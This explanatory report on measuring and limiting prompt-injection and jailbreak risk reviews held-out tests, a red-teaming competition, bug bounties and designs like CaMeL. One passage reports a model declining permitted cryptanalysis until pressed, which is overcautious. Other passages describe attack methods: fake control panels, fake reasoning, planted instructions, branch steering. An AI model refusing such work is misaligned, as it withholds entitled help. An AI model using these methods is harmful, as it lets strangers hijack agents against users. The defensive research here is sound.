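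Researchers had already identified the assumption that failed. In 2024, Luo and colleagues found a different symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original security assumptions, and the designers amended the assumption to allow for it. In *HAWK* (May 2025), van Gent and Pulles showed that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the grid could recover the key at least quadratically faster, which would halve the number of security bits. They had no such symmetry and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. A post in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion among cryptographers, quotes NIST as saying that a primary challenge for HAWK would be a fuller understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

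Van Gent and Pulles had in effect negated an assumption and derived the consequence 14 months before anyone could carry out the attack, so hindsight doesn't explain this case. Straznickas and Weis use Van Gent and Pulles's method for the final step. But even if reviewers knew which assumption to worry about, they couldn't know whether it was false until someone did the search.

Finding the attack may not have required a major discovery. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), writes that it "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. If so, HAWK's security had depended partly on the shortage of experts with time to examine it, and AI greatly reduced the expert time such work takes.

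Other assumptions have held up better. In the same project, the model improved the best attack on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800 but did not break the full cipher, which experts have studied for 25 years. An AI reviewer can also evidently share the assumptions it is supposed to question. The model at first declined to look for an attack on AES because it considered improving on existing work impossible, and the researcher had to press it to continue.

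The developer of an email assistant depends on similar estimates of effort. In the last row of the table, the developer assumes that finding an attack takes too much skilled work, which was more plausible before FAR.AI showed that some leading models could be broken for under $300. Such an entry should include a price and a date, and the team should review it whenever attackers gain access to a better model. Other entries need review when the product changes, such as when the assistant gains a memory or a new tool.

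When nobody can settle whether an assumption holds, the remaining option is to prepare for it to fail. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems related to current encryption standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found the attack far from practical against those standards but expected it to improve. They advised organisations to use the highest security level they can support, consider combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a single scheme quickly. An assistant's developer can prepare similarly by choosing a design that limits the harm a hijacked model can do.

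## How can resistance to unpublished attacks be measured?

Testers can't run an attack that nobody has invented, so they measure resistance to new attacks with substitutes. They can use an old attack that the defence has not been exposed to, or pay people to find a new one. Every substitute lacks something that a real new attack might have, so a score is useful only if the reader knows what that is.

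### Old attacks that are new to the defence

Testers can estimate resistance to unpublished attacks by holding out a class of known attacks to stand in for one the developer had not thought of. As Zaro did with network attacks, they retrain the defence without that class, attack it with that class, and repeat this for each other class. They have to remove whole classes because a random split of individual attacks can put one wording of a jailbreak in the training data and another in the test. They also have to keep the held-out class from influencing manual decisions, such as where to set a detector's threshold.

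The method requires retraining once per attack class, which is practical for small detectors like Zaro's but not for a leading language model. A leading model's general training data also probably describes the held-out attack, so the attack is absent only from its safety training. When the method fails, it is usually because a closely related attack stays in the training data. For example, Zaro's detectors recognised floods from many machines after training on floods from one.

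Testers can split attacks by date, freezing the defence on a certain day and testing it only against attacks that appeared later, as Holm did with an old set of Snort rules. This imitates what happens after a product's release and doesn't require testers to draw boundaries between classes of attack. It takes little effort, but testers must either wait for new attacks or test an outdated defence. The later attacks may also be rewordings of earlier ones, or differ from them in ways unrelated to age.

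Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Blind, Not Weak*, 2026) found a difference of this second kind in their own data. They studied guards, which are separate models that screen requests before an AI model answers them. Many guards read only text, so a harmful request drawn as an image gets past them. The researchers built a preprocessor that transcribes images and restates encoded requests in plain English for the guard to check. They implemented it on May 31, 2026, and tested it on eleven attacks, including four that they added to their suite on July 16.

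They tried five guards with each of two models, which makes ten pairs. For each pair, they measured how many harmful requests at least one attack got through, with and without the preprocessor. The last column shows in how many pairs it made a statistically significant improvement:

| Attacks in the test | Text attacks | Image attacks | Pairs in which the preprocessor helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 5 | 6 | 0 of 10 |
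| The seven earlier ones | 5 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| The four added later | 0 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
| The two earlier image attacks | 0 | 2 | 8 of 10 |

The preprocessor does better on the later attacks than on those its developers started with because all four later attacks use images. The two earlier image attacks gave the same result, so the difference comes from the type of input rather than the date. The preprocessor helps with images because it gives a text-only guard content it could not read before, whereas the guard could already read the text attacks. Zhang and colleagues added the last row to separate the effect of date from that of input type. Anyone who splits attacks by date can do the same by comparing late attacks with early ones of the same type.

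The dates also show when the team added each attack rather than when it was invented. At least two of the four attacks added later came from papers published in 2025, before the preprocessor existed.

The study also shows how much leaving out one class of attack can change the conclusion. CodeAttack hides a harmful request in a programming task. The preprocessor restates the program in plain English, which removes clues that some guards rely on. This raised CodeAttack's average success rate from 36% to 52%, although the preprocessor lowered the rates of nine of the other ten attacks. When CodeAttack was left out, the preprocessor helped significantly in nine of the ten pairs instead of none. If nobody had published CodeAttack before the study, Zhang and colleagues would have had good reason to conclude that the preprocessor worked.

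Holding out harmful requests is much easier than holding out attacks, but it does not measure resistance to new attacks. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments with the same eleven attacks on 100 requests they had not used before and found no significant difference in 32 comparisons. This shows that they had not tuned the preprocessor to particular requests.

### Searching for attacks on a particular defence

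An adaptive search simulates an attacker who studies the defence and has a given budget. Its main cost is computing. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that PAIR, one of the cheaper methods, needs up to 60 answers each from the attacking model, the target and the judge to test a single harmful request. Researchers often save money by testing fewer requests, sometimes as few as 40.

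A search for attacks can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In one of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, mishandling a single space character reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. Other small choices that a competent researcher might make moved its success rate against another model between 71% and 85%. Automatically written attacks can fail for unrelated reasons too. Zhang and colleagues had a language model translate harmful requests into classical Chinese, and it refused 26 out of 100. The test used these refusals in place of attacks, so they could only count as successes for the defence.

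CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests also attacking an unguarded version of the same model as a control. If the search for attacks fails there too, its failure against the guarded version is no evidence that the guard works.

Even a competent search may try only variations on known attacks, as Nasr and colleagues' search apparently did. An adaptive test therefore mostly measures how well a defence withstands skilled attackers using known classes of attack.

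### A competition with 464 attackers

People may try attacks that a search program would not, and a competition offers many of them prizes for attacking the same systems. The company Gray Swan ran a large competition in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design it, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people spent three weeks trying to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, for $40,000 in prizes.

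The 41 scenarios involved office and household tools, program code and graphical interfaces. In each one, participants wrote the text for one place that an attacker might control, such as an email or a comment in a program. They could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In seven others only the action counted, and in two only the reply.

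Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the requirements in only about half of those.

The success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt, because they include every rough draft. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%, and Gemini in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, since real attackers usually know less. That may be true for a typical attempt but not for the best attack, because a participant's failed drafts lower the average, while a criminal can practise in private and send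 only the draft that works.

Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the end, which suggests that a longer competition would have produced more. But the competition seems to have produced thousands of new instances of attacks and few new classes, if any. One participant's template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, the most successful was inserting fake reasoning for the agent to continue. The next two were telling the agent to stop checking for danger and offering it rewards or threatening it, both of which researchers had discussed long before.

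### Which attacks work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

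Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to break a well-trained model. This is plausible, but the choice of scenarios may explain part of the difference. The 44 attacks come only from scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed, which may have been the easiest to attack on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which would make attacks seem to transfer more widely.

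Because of this unevenness, the model an attack was found on matters as much as whether the attack is new. A developer who tests a strong new model with unpublished attacks found on weak models will probably get an excellent score, even if the model has serious weaknesses of its own. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because they show what dedicated attackers can find against models that already resist static attacks.

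### What competitions cost

The prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per success, not counting computing and the organisers' time. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that an earlier competition produced 1.8 million attacks on agents powered by 22 models, with more than 60,000 successes. Gray Swan gives the competition's prize pool as $171,800, or less than $3 per success. But only 161 of the thousands of participants received any money, so most of the work was unpaid.

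Competition results depend on what the prizes reward. If every success earns points, participants have good reason to reuse a template that works instead of spending a week on an idea that may fail. A few skilled participants also found a disproportionate share of the attacks, so a different group might have produced noticeably different results.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a new version in October offers $300,000 in prizes.

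### Private test sets

A competition also produces attacks that testers can keep secret. A private test set stands in for attacks that exist but the developer has not seen. Gray Swan published its scenarios and scoring software but kept nearly all the attack texts private, and it offers to test other models on them. The public set contains 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that did not work on any closed model.

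Keeping attacks secret prevents outsiders from examining them or checking whether the scoring is fair, and someone trustworthy has to run every test. Private sets also become outdated because they contain attacks on older models.

Another weakness is that secret attacks may closely resemble attacks the developer has seen. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that AI developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open models for training, while the rest stay private for future tests. The template with the fake control panel worked on nine models, so a model could be trained on it using the developer's share of the data and then tested on it again in the private set. A good score would show that the model had not simply memorised the test, but it would be weak evidence of resistance to a new class of attack.

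### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a weakness in a product. Like real attackers, participants choose their own targets and methods, so they can find problems that none of the testers' scenarios covered. The company pays only for results, but a single result can be expensive. OpenAI offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

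A bounty doesn't produce a success rate, because nobody counts the failed attempts. A month without reports could mean that the product is secure, nobody looked, or somebody found a weakness and didn't report it. The company can partly solve this by setting a time limit and recording every attempt. Gray Swan's three-week bounty for prompt injections against production agents, sponsored by Beam's makers and other AI companies, comes closer to this design. It tests agents in the software that real products use, so it could also expose faults outside the model.

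### No successes in 300 attempts

Once testers have counted attempts, they can calculate how much a clean result rules out. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts, each with the same probability p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, they set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

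If the true success rate were above 1%, testers would see 300 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. For n attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

This only works if the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers wrote ten rewordings of each of 30 attacks, and all ten rewordings of an attack tend to succeed or fail together. The testers then have closer to 30 independent results than 300, and the limit rises to almost 10%.

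The limit also applies only to further attempts drawn in the same way, so 300 failed attacks in the text of emails don't limit the success rate of instructions hidden in images.

### Estimating how many attacks belong to unseen classes

When some attacks do succeed, testers can ask how likely the next success is to come from a class they have not seen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this with a simple count. If n is the number of successful attacks and f₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once among them, the estimated probability is:

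f₁ / n

Suppose testers have 200 successful attacks, and three classes appear only once. The estimate is 3/200, or 1.5%.

Classes that appear once matter because they help estimate the chance that the next attack will belong to a new class. If we set aside one of the 200 attacks at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its class is missing from the other 199 only if it is the sole example of that class. This is true of three of the 200 attacks, so the chance is 3 in 200.

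With so few rare classes, luck has a large effect on the estimate. If the same testers had found only one class exactly once, instead of three such classes, the estimate would have been 0.5%, and with six it would have been 3%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a paper on estimating what language models know, warns that the Good-Turing estimate has extremely high variance.

The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide attacks into classes. It is 100% if they treat each of the 200 attacks as its own class, because every class then appears once, and zero if they put all of them under "prompt injection". Dziemian and colleagues reduced nearly 1,000 groups of similar strategies to 27. Merging classes in this way can lower the estimate but never raise it, so testers should decide on the classes before counting and publish the list.

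Even a perfect estimate would measure only how often successes come from unseen classes, not how dangerous those classes are. The 1.5% could all come from one class that works nearly every time against any defence, but that few testers think of.

### How software testers use the estimate

Software testers face a similar problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. If a week of this produces no crash, they want to know how likely the next input is to cause one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this with methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It treats each path that an input can take through the program's code as a species.

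Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-handling library. In 12 hours, it generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program were each taken by only one input. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and no input had caused a crash. In this experiment an unseen crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause a crash was also at most about 0.8 in a million. A tester can use this estimate to decide when further testing is no longer worthwhile.

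Böhme stresses that the estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a critical vulnerability that a researcher found in DjVuLibre, a library for reading an old document format. Two Linux document viewers installed the library by default on millions of computers, but Google's large fuzzing service left it out when testing the viewers' other components. Even a low risk estimate for the tested code could not account for a flaw in code that the fuzzer never ran.

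The estimate can also be much too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program with a long, rarely used branch. When the hundredth input enters that branch for the first time, it reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The number of pieces seen only once jumps to 1,021, and dividing that by 100 inputs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

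Testers of AI systems would need this correction if they label attacks by technique, since one attack often uses several. Dziemian and colleagues assigned an average of four strategies to each attempt. If three techniques each appear only once among 200 successful attacks, all in the same attack, the estimate is 1.5% without the correction and 0.5% with it.

### Attackers who look for something new

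Both calculations assume that the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An attacker who is looking for something new breaks this assumption.

An attacker who learns that the testers' 300 attacks in email text failed will switch to calendar invitations or images. The 1% limit is still correct for the attacks the testers tried, but the attacker is no longer using those.

The 1.5% estimate fails in a similar way. It means that testers who continue as before should need about 67 more successes, on average, to find one from an unseen class. An attacker who discards every idea that resembles a known attack skips most of that work, and all of their successes come from unseen classes. If the developer fixes every class the testers found, the share of successes from unseen classes also rises from an estimated 1.5% to 100%, because only attacks from classes the testers missed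 can still succeed.

Fuzzing provides evidence that this problem is serious even when the attacker is a fairly simple program. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimates designed for fuzzers without this ability substantially understate the risk for fuzzers that learn. An engineer who trusted those estimates might stop fuzzing even though reaching the intended level of safety would take orders of magnitude longer.

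Böhme and colleagues propose estimates that allow for this kind of learning. But they were modeling a program whose rules for choosing the next input are written down, and it is much harder to model how a person decides what to try after a failure. The roadmap *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) sensibly limits such estimates to an attacker with similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. For an AI system, the estimates would presumably also require the attacker to look in the same places as the tester.

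### A template for reporting results

Since no single number covers every kind of attack, a useful report keeps the results for known, reworded, adaptive and held-out attacks apart. This invented example is for an email assistant with a filter that blocks suspicious messages:

| Test | Successes | 95% range | Success rate without the filter | Attacker's budget | False-positive rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
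| Known attacks, unchanged | 0 of 300 attempts | Below 1% | 35% | One try per attack | 0.2% | October 2026 |
| Known attacks, reworded | 6 of 300 attempts | 0.7–4.3% | 38% | One try per attack | 0.2% | October 2026 |
| Adaptive attacks | 18 of 40 scenarios | 29–62% | 90% | 200 queries per scenario, full knowledge of the filter | 0.2% | November 2026 |
| Held-out class: instructions in images | 28 of 50 attempts | 41–70% | 60% | One try per attack | 0.3% | November 2026 |
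| Held-out class: instructions split over several emails | 2 of 50 attempts | 0.5–14% | 5% | One try per attack | 0.2% | November 2026 |

Adding up the rows would give 54 successful attacks in 740 tests, or 7%, which doesn't describe the filter's performance in any single row. The filter is excellent against known attacks but almost useless against instructions in images, where it lowers the success rate only from 60% to 56%. The attacks in the last row rarely worked even without the filter, so the filter contributes little to the low success rate there.

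The ranges show how much of a result could be luck. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 58%, too wide a range for ranking two similar defences. They also find that researchers often compare attacks with different budgets, so the budget column should list queries, computing and working hours wherever they matter.

Testers who try several attacks on each request should also report how many requests had at least one successful attack. With the best guard in Zhang and colleagues' study, the average attack succeeded about 20% of the time or less, but for 66% of requests to one model and 82% to the other, at least one of the eleven attacks succeeded.

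Evaluations should report the false-positive rate alongside the attack success rate, because a defence can nearly always stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. Zhang and colleagues had one guard, WildGuard, check both the original and the restated version of each request. The share of harmful requests that at least one attack got through fell from 77% to 43%, but the share of harmless requests refused, in a set chosen to look suspicious, rose from 48% to 83%. Developers have to measure false positives again for each held-out class, because retraining the filter without that class may change how it treats ordinary messages.

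Test results should include the version of the system as well as the date. If the company replaces the assistant's model in December, the November results describe a product that customers no longer use.

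## How can damage be limited when an attack goes unrecognised?

Signatures, anomaly detectors and classifiers can stop an attack only if they detect it. Software engineers have also built defences that don't require detection. Some remove a condition that a whole class of attacks depends on, and others restrict what an attacker can do after getting in.

### Removing what an attack needs

SQL injection is an attack on programs that build database commands from text supplied by strangers. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by inserting whatever the customer enters as a name into a database command. An attacker can enter text that changes the command, and the database will run it. A filter that looks for suspicious text can miss an attack because there are many ways to write one.

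A parameterised query makes the filter unnecessary. In an example from GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022), the program gives the database a command with a question mark where the name belongs, and supplies the name separately. The database treats anything supplied this way as a name, so the attacker's text fails to match a customer. This works just as well against text that nobody has thought of yet. But some parts of a command can't be parameterised, and programmers have to protect those in other ways. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but it took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults.

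Memory-safe programming languages remove another condition that some attacks need. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data, and an attacker who controls what it writes may be able to take over the program. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors by checking code before and while it runs. Google has been writing more and more of Android in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

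Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in about five million lines. Even if four more remain undiscovered, the rate would be one per million lines, about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. People have had longer to search the older code, so the true difference may be smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

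Google fixed that one flaw before release. It was in "unsafe" code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust and lets programmers do things that Rust normally forbids. Even without the fix, a second safeguard would have prevented attackers from exploiting the flaw. Android surrounds some blocks of memory with forbidden areas, and a program that writes into one crashes. The crash stopped the damage and helped engineers find the flaw. Neither safeguard does much about the 80% or more of Android's vulnerabilities that don't involve memory.

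### Language models have no such boundary

David C argues that prompt injection needs a different approach from SQL injection because a language model receives instructions and data as a single input, with no equivalent of the question mark that serves as a placeholder for data in a parameterised SQL query. Defences such as Spotlighting and Meta SecAlign only make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction.

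David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a stranger can trick into using its powers. The worst outcome of a hijack is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. This makes the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system has only the permissions its job requires, particularly important. Saar's *AI Agent Security* (2026) similarly recommends basing an agent's permissions on the damage it could do.

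One simple rule, which David C takes from an online discussion, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open the user's files, because the stranger can't. The rule is safe, but it blocks some legitimate tasks. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a private file he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in notes that other people can edit. The assistant has to read the notes to find the address, and the rule then forbids it from sending the file.

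### Planning before reading

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting such an assistant into a privileged model, which plans the task and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found in this design. The quarantined model still has to find Bob's address, so an instruction in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead.

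The researchers' own design, CaMeL, deals with this flaw by tracking where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
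2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results without showing them to the privileged model.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model for a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the restrictions.
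5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes. An instruction to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. If the instruction gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return that address. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a suitable policy can block the message or require the user's approval. Neither protection depends on how the attacker worded the instruction.

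### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL can't finish every task that an unprotected agent can. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for teams of agents that manage industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

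Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in its program. The design is especially unsuited to tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data, such as working through a to-do list that a colleague has emailed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so their figures don't reflect the drawbacks of step 5. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. If a company left the checks off to complete more tasks, nothing would stop the document from going to the false address.

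Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested security, on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it. These were AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, and GPT-5.5 withstood all of them without CaMeL, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The argument that injected text can't add a step to the program is a better reason to trust CaMeL. Researchers have since looked for cases where that argument fails or doesn't protect the user.

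### What an attacker can still change

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's program may still be able to choose which of the existing steps it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The program has to allow for anything that might appear on the screen, so it contains about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. One branch might make the agent click to close a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can then lead the agent to the attacker's website without containing any instruction.

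Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies that work for emails are hard to apply here, because software can check a message's recipient, while a click is only a position on the screen. The agents also kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the design.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) found that branch steering succeeded in 65 of 74 attacks (87.8%) against this version of CaMeL and in 67 of the same 74 (90.5%) against an ordinary agent. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading therefore gave almost no protection against an attack that didn't need to change the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues propose also fixing in advance the destinations and other details that each branch may use. This reduced the success rate to zero and preserved 97% of the agent's usefulness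 on ordinary tasks. Because they also designed the test, somebody else should try to break the defence before anyone relies on it.

Attackers can also exploit the boundary between two protected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then had a third agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider. Neither the coordinator nor the database agent changed its program, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so its privileged model added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

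The proposed remedy works like a parameterised query. The coordinator sends its instruction and the data separately, and the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instruction. No tested attack succeeded against this version, and its completion rate on the industrial tasks was only 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL tracks data. CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes that value. Suppose a program changes a public value only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the value keeps its old content and public label, but anyone who sees that it hasn't changed learns that the balance is high. They also found that because CaMeL retries failed programs, it could reveal a secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. Twenty such answers are enough to identify any whole number below a million. An attacker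 could exploit these errors only through a program with the right structure, and a privileged model that never reads untrusted text is unlikely to write one by accident.

Garby and colleagues built a replacement and used a proof checker to verify that it tracks data correctly. In AgentDojo's banking environment, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the agent's program had explicitly marked untrusted data as trusted. The replacement allows this because some tasks need it, and the proof doesn't show whether an exception was wise.

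Even a perfect interpreter will enforce a bad policy. Somebody has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date, which Tallam and Miller expect will be difficult for organisations with hundreds of tools. *SoK* notes that individually reasonable permissions can also be unsafe in combination. For example, one policy might let the assistant copy a private file to a shared folder, while another lets outsiders read that folder.

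Asking users to approve doubtful actions makes them partly responsible for catching attacks. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users who see too many requests may start approving all of them. Tallam and Miller would let the assistant read harmless data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changes within the user's own account, and require stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. This would reduce the number of requests, but an attack could still succeed if the user were deceived into approving a single harmful action.

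Some policy mistakes can be caught before the assistant does anything. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts CaMeL's program into a diagram of every path it could take, then uses a program called a model checker to look for a path that breaks a rule. If a rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, the checker rejects any program with a path that does so. The privileged model then receives that path so it can correct the program. This method checks every branch an attacker might choose, but only against rules that somebody has written. The diagram also simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects safe programs.

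### Assuming the hijack has succeeded

Testers usually search for attacks, but to test damage limits they can assume that an attacker has taken control of the agent by some unknown means, and measure what happens next. David C's description of the worst case suggests giving a tester direct use of the agent's tools. The tester works in a copy of the system with invented data, and records what they could read, send, delete or spend. The company's security staff should not know when the test will start, because it also measures how soon they notice and how much they can undo.

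A limit on damage should count only if software outside the model enforces it. A hijacked model can ignore an instruction to send at most 20 messages a day, but a mail server can enforce that limit whatever the model does.

For a design like CaMeL, the tester should first take the place of the quarantined model, because it reads the untrusted text. The tester can then return any value of the permitted type, and so steer the program into any branch that depends on those values. They should then repeat the test as the privileged model, in case its isolation fails.

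The results for an email assistant might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and the restricted design assumes one file per message:

| | Broad permissions | Restricted permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Read | All mail and 5,000 files | Recent mail and 200 files |
| Send | Ten files a minute to anyone | 20 files a day to known contacts, others only with approval |
| Delete | Permanently | To a bin that keeps items for 30 days |
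| Spend | Unlimited paid computing | $5 a day |
| Time until someone notices | Three days | Ten minutes if the attacker tries a blocked action, otherwise three days |
| Undo | Nothing | Deletions, but not sent files |

Suppose the assistant can reach N files and send r of them a day, and someone stops it after t days. The number of files it can leak is then at most

the smaller of N and r × t

With broad permissions, the attacker can take all 5,000 files in a little over eight hours, so noticing after one day instead of three would save none of them. With restricted permissions, an attacker who has taken over a known contact's account can still collect 60 files in three days by avoiding every blocked action. Noticing after one day would reduce that to 20. Faster detection therefore helps little until the company limits how quickly the assistant can do harm.

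Security staff may also notice an attack before it succeeds. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to perfect one, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal those attempts. An attacker who practised on a private copy of the system would leave no such trace, so the tester should also try a hijack in which every call succeeds the first time.

This kind of test avoids the main weakness of testing with a list of attacks, because the result doesn't depend on whether the testers thought of the right one. But it doesn't show how likely a hijack is, and a company needs some idea of that to decide how much usefulness to give up for tighter limits. The company can still rule out some designs without knowing the probability. If a single hijack could empty its bank account, even a very low probability may be unacceptable. David C advises that a language model may be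 the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Harm without a tool call

Restricting a model's tools does little against a jailbreak when the answer itself is harmful. If a user gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, there is no message or payment to block. CaMeL isn't meant to prevent this, because it treats the user's request as trusted. The nearest equivalent of a parameterised query would be a model that had never learned the dangerous information, but it would also be less useful to people with good reasons to ask. Developers therefore still need classifiers and safety training for this kind of harm.

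Trusting the user's request can also be a mistake when the user means well. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker might trick someone into giving the assistant a harmful prompt, for example through a phishing message. If the user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the privileged model treats it as part of the user's instructions. Labels can be wrong in the same way, for example when a stranger's attachment is saved among the user's trusted files.

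Text can also do harm after it leaves the system. CaMeL doesn't inspect what the assistant tells the user, so a summary of a stranger's document could include a planted request to forward a file to a particular address. Even if the assistant isn't allowed to send the file there, the user could believe the request and send it themselves.

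## When are tests against known attacks still worth running?

Most attackers have no reason to invent new methods if old ones still work on enough victims. A developer who blocks the old methods may therefore stop most of the attacks it faces. Records of break-ins on ordinary computer networks give this argument a good deal of support.

### What attackers exploit

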